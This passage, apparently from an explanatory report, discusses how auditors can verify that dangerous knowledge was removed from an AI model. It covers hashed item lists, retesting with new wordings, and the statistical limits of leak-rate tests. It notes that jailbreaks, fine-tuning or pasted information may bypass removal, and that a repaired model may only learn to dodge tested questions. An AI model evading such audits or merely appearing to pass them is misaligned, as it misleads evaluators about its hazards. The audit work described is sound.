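One compromise is to publish the survival curves and the results for each grade of severity, but replace the questions with code numbers. A government institute or another trusted auditor could hold the questions and confirm the results. Before testing, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the item list and the pass rule. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the text but doesn't reveal its content, so the auditor could later verify that the developer hadn't dropped an inconvenient item. But outsiders couldn't check whether the experts chose and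 graded the items sensibly, and attackers could learn that something critical survived even from a table without questions.

A developer who learns which items leaked will try to remove them and test again. The second test needs wordings that the developer did not use in the repair. Otherwise the model may only have learned to avoid certain questions, as happened when Paul and colleagues tried to remove scientific claims.

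### Beyond the item list

The confidence intervals apply only to the kind of question the auditor asked. They don't cover jailbreaks, fine-tuning or a user who pastes the missing information into the prompt, unless the auditor repeats the whole procedure under those conditions. A model with low leak rates for separate facts may still be able to carry out a task that combines them, and collecting 299 attempts at such a task takes much more work than collecting 299 short answers.

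Collecting more answers also can't reveal a surviving item that isn't on the list. Suppose a field contains 10,000 dangerous facts, and an auditor tests a random 1,273 of them and finds them all gone. At 95% confidence, up to about 20 of the others could still have survived. Real lists give less assurance than a random sample, because experts write questions about the dangers they can think of, and developers tend to look for material to remove in the same places.
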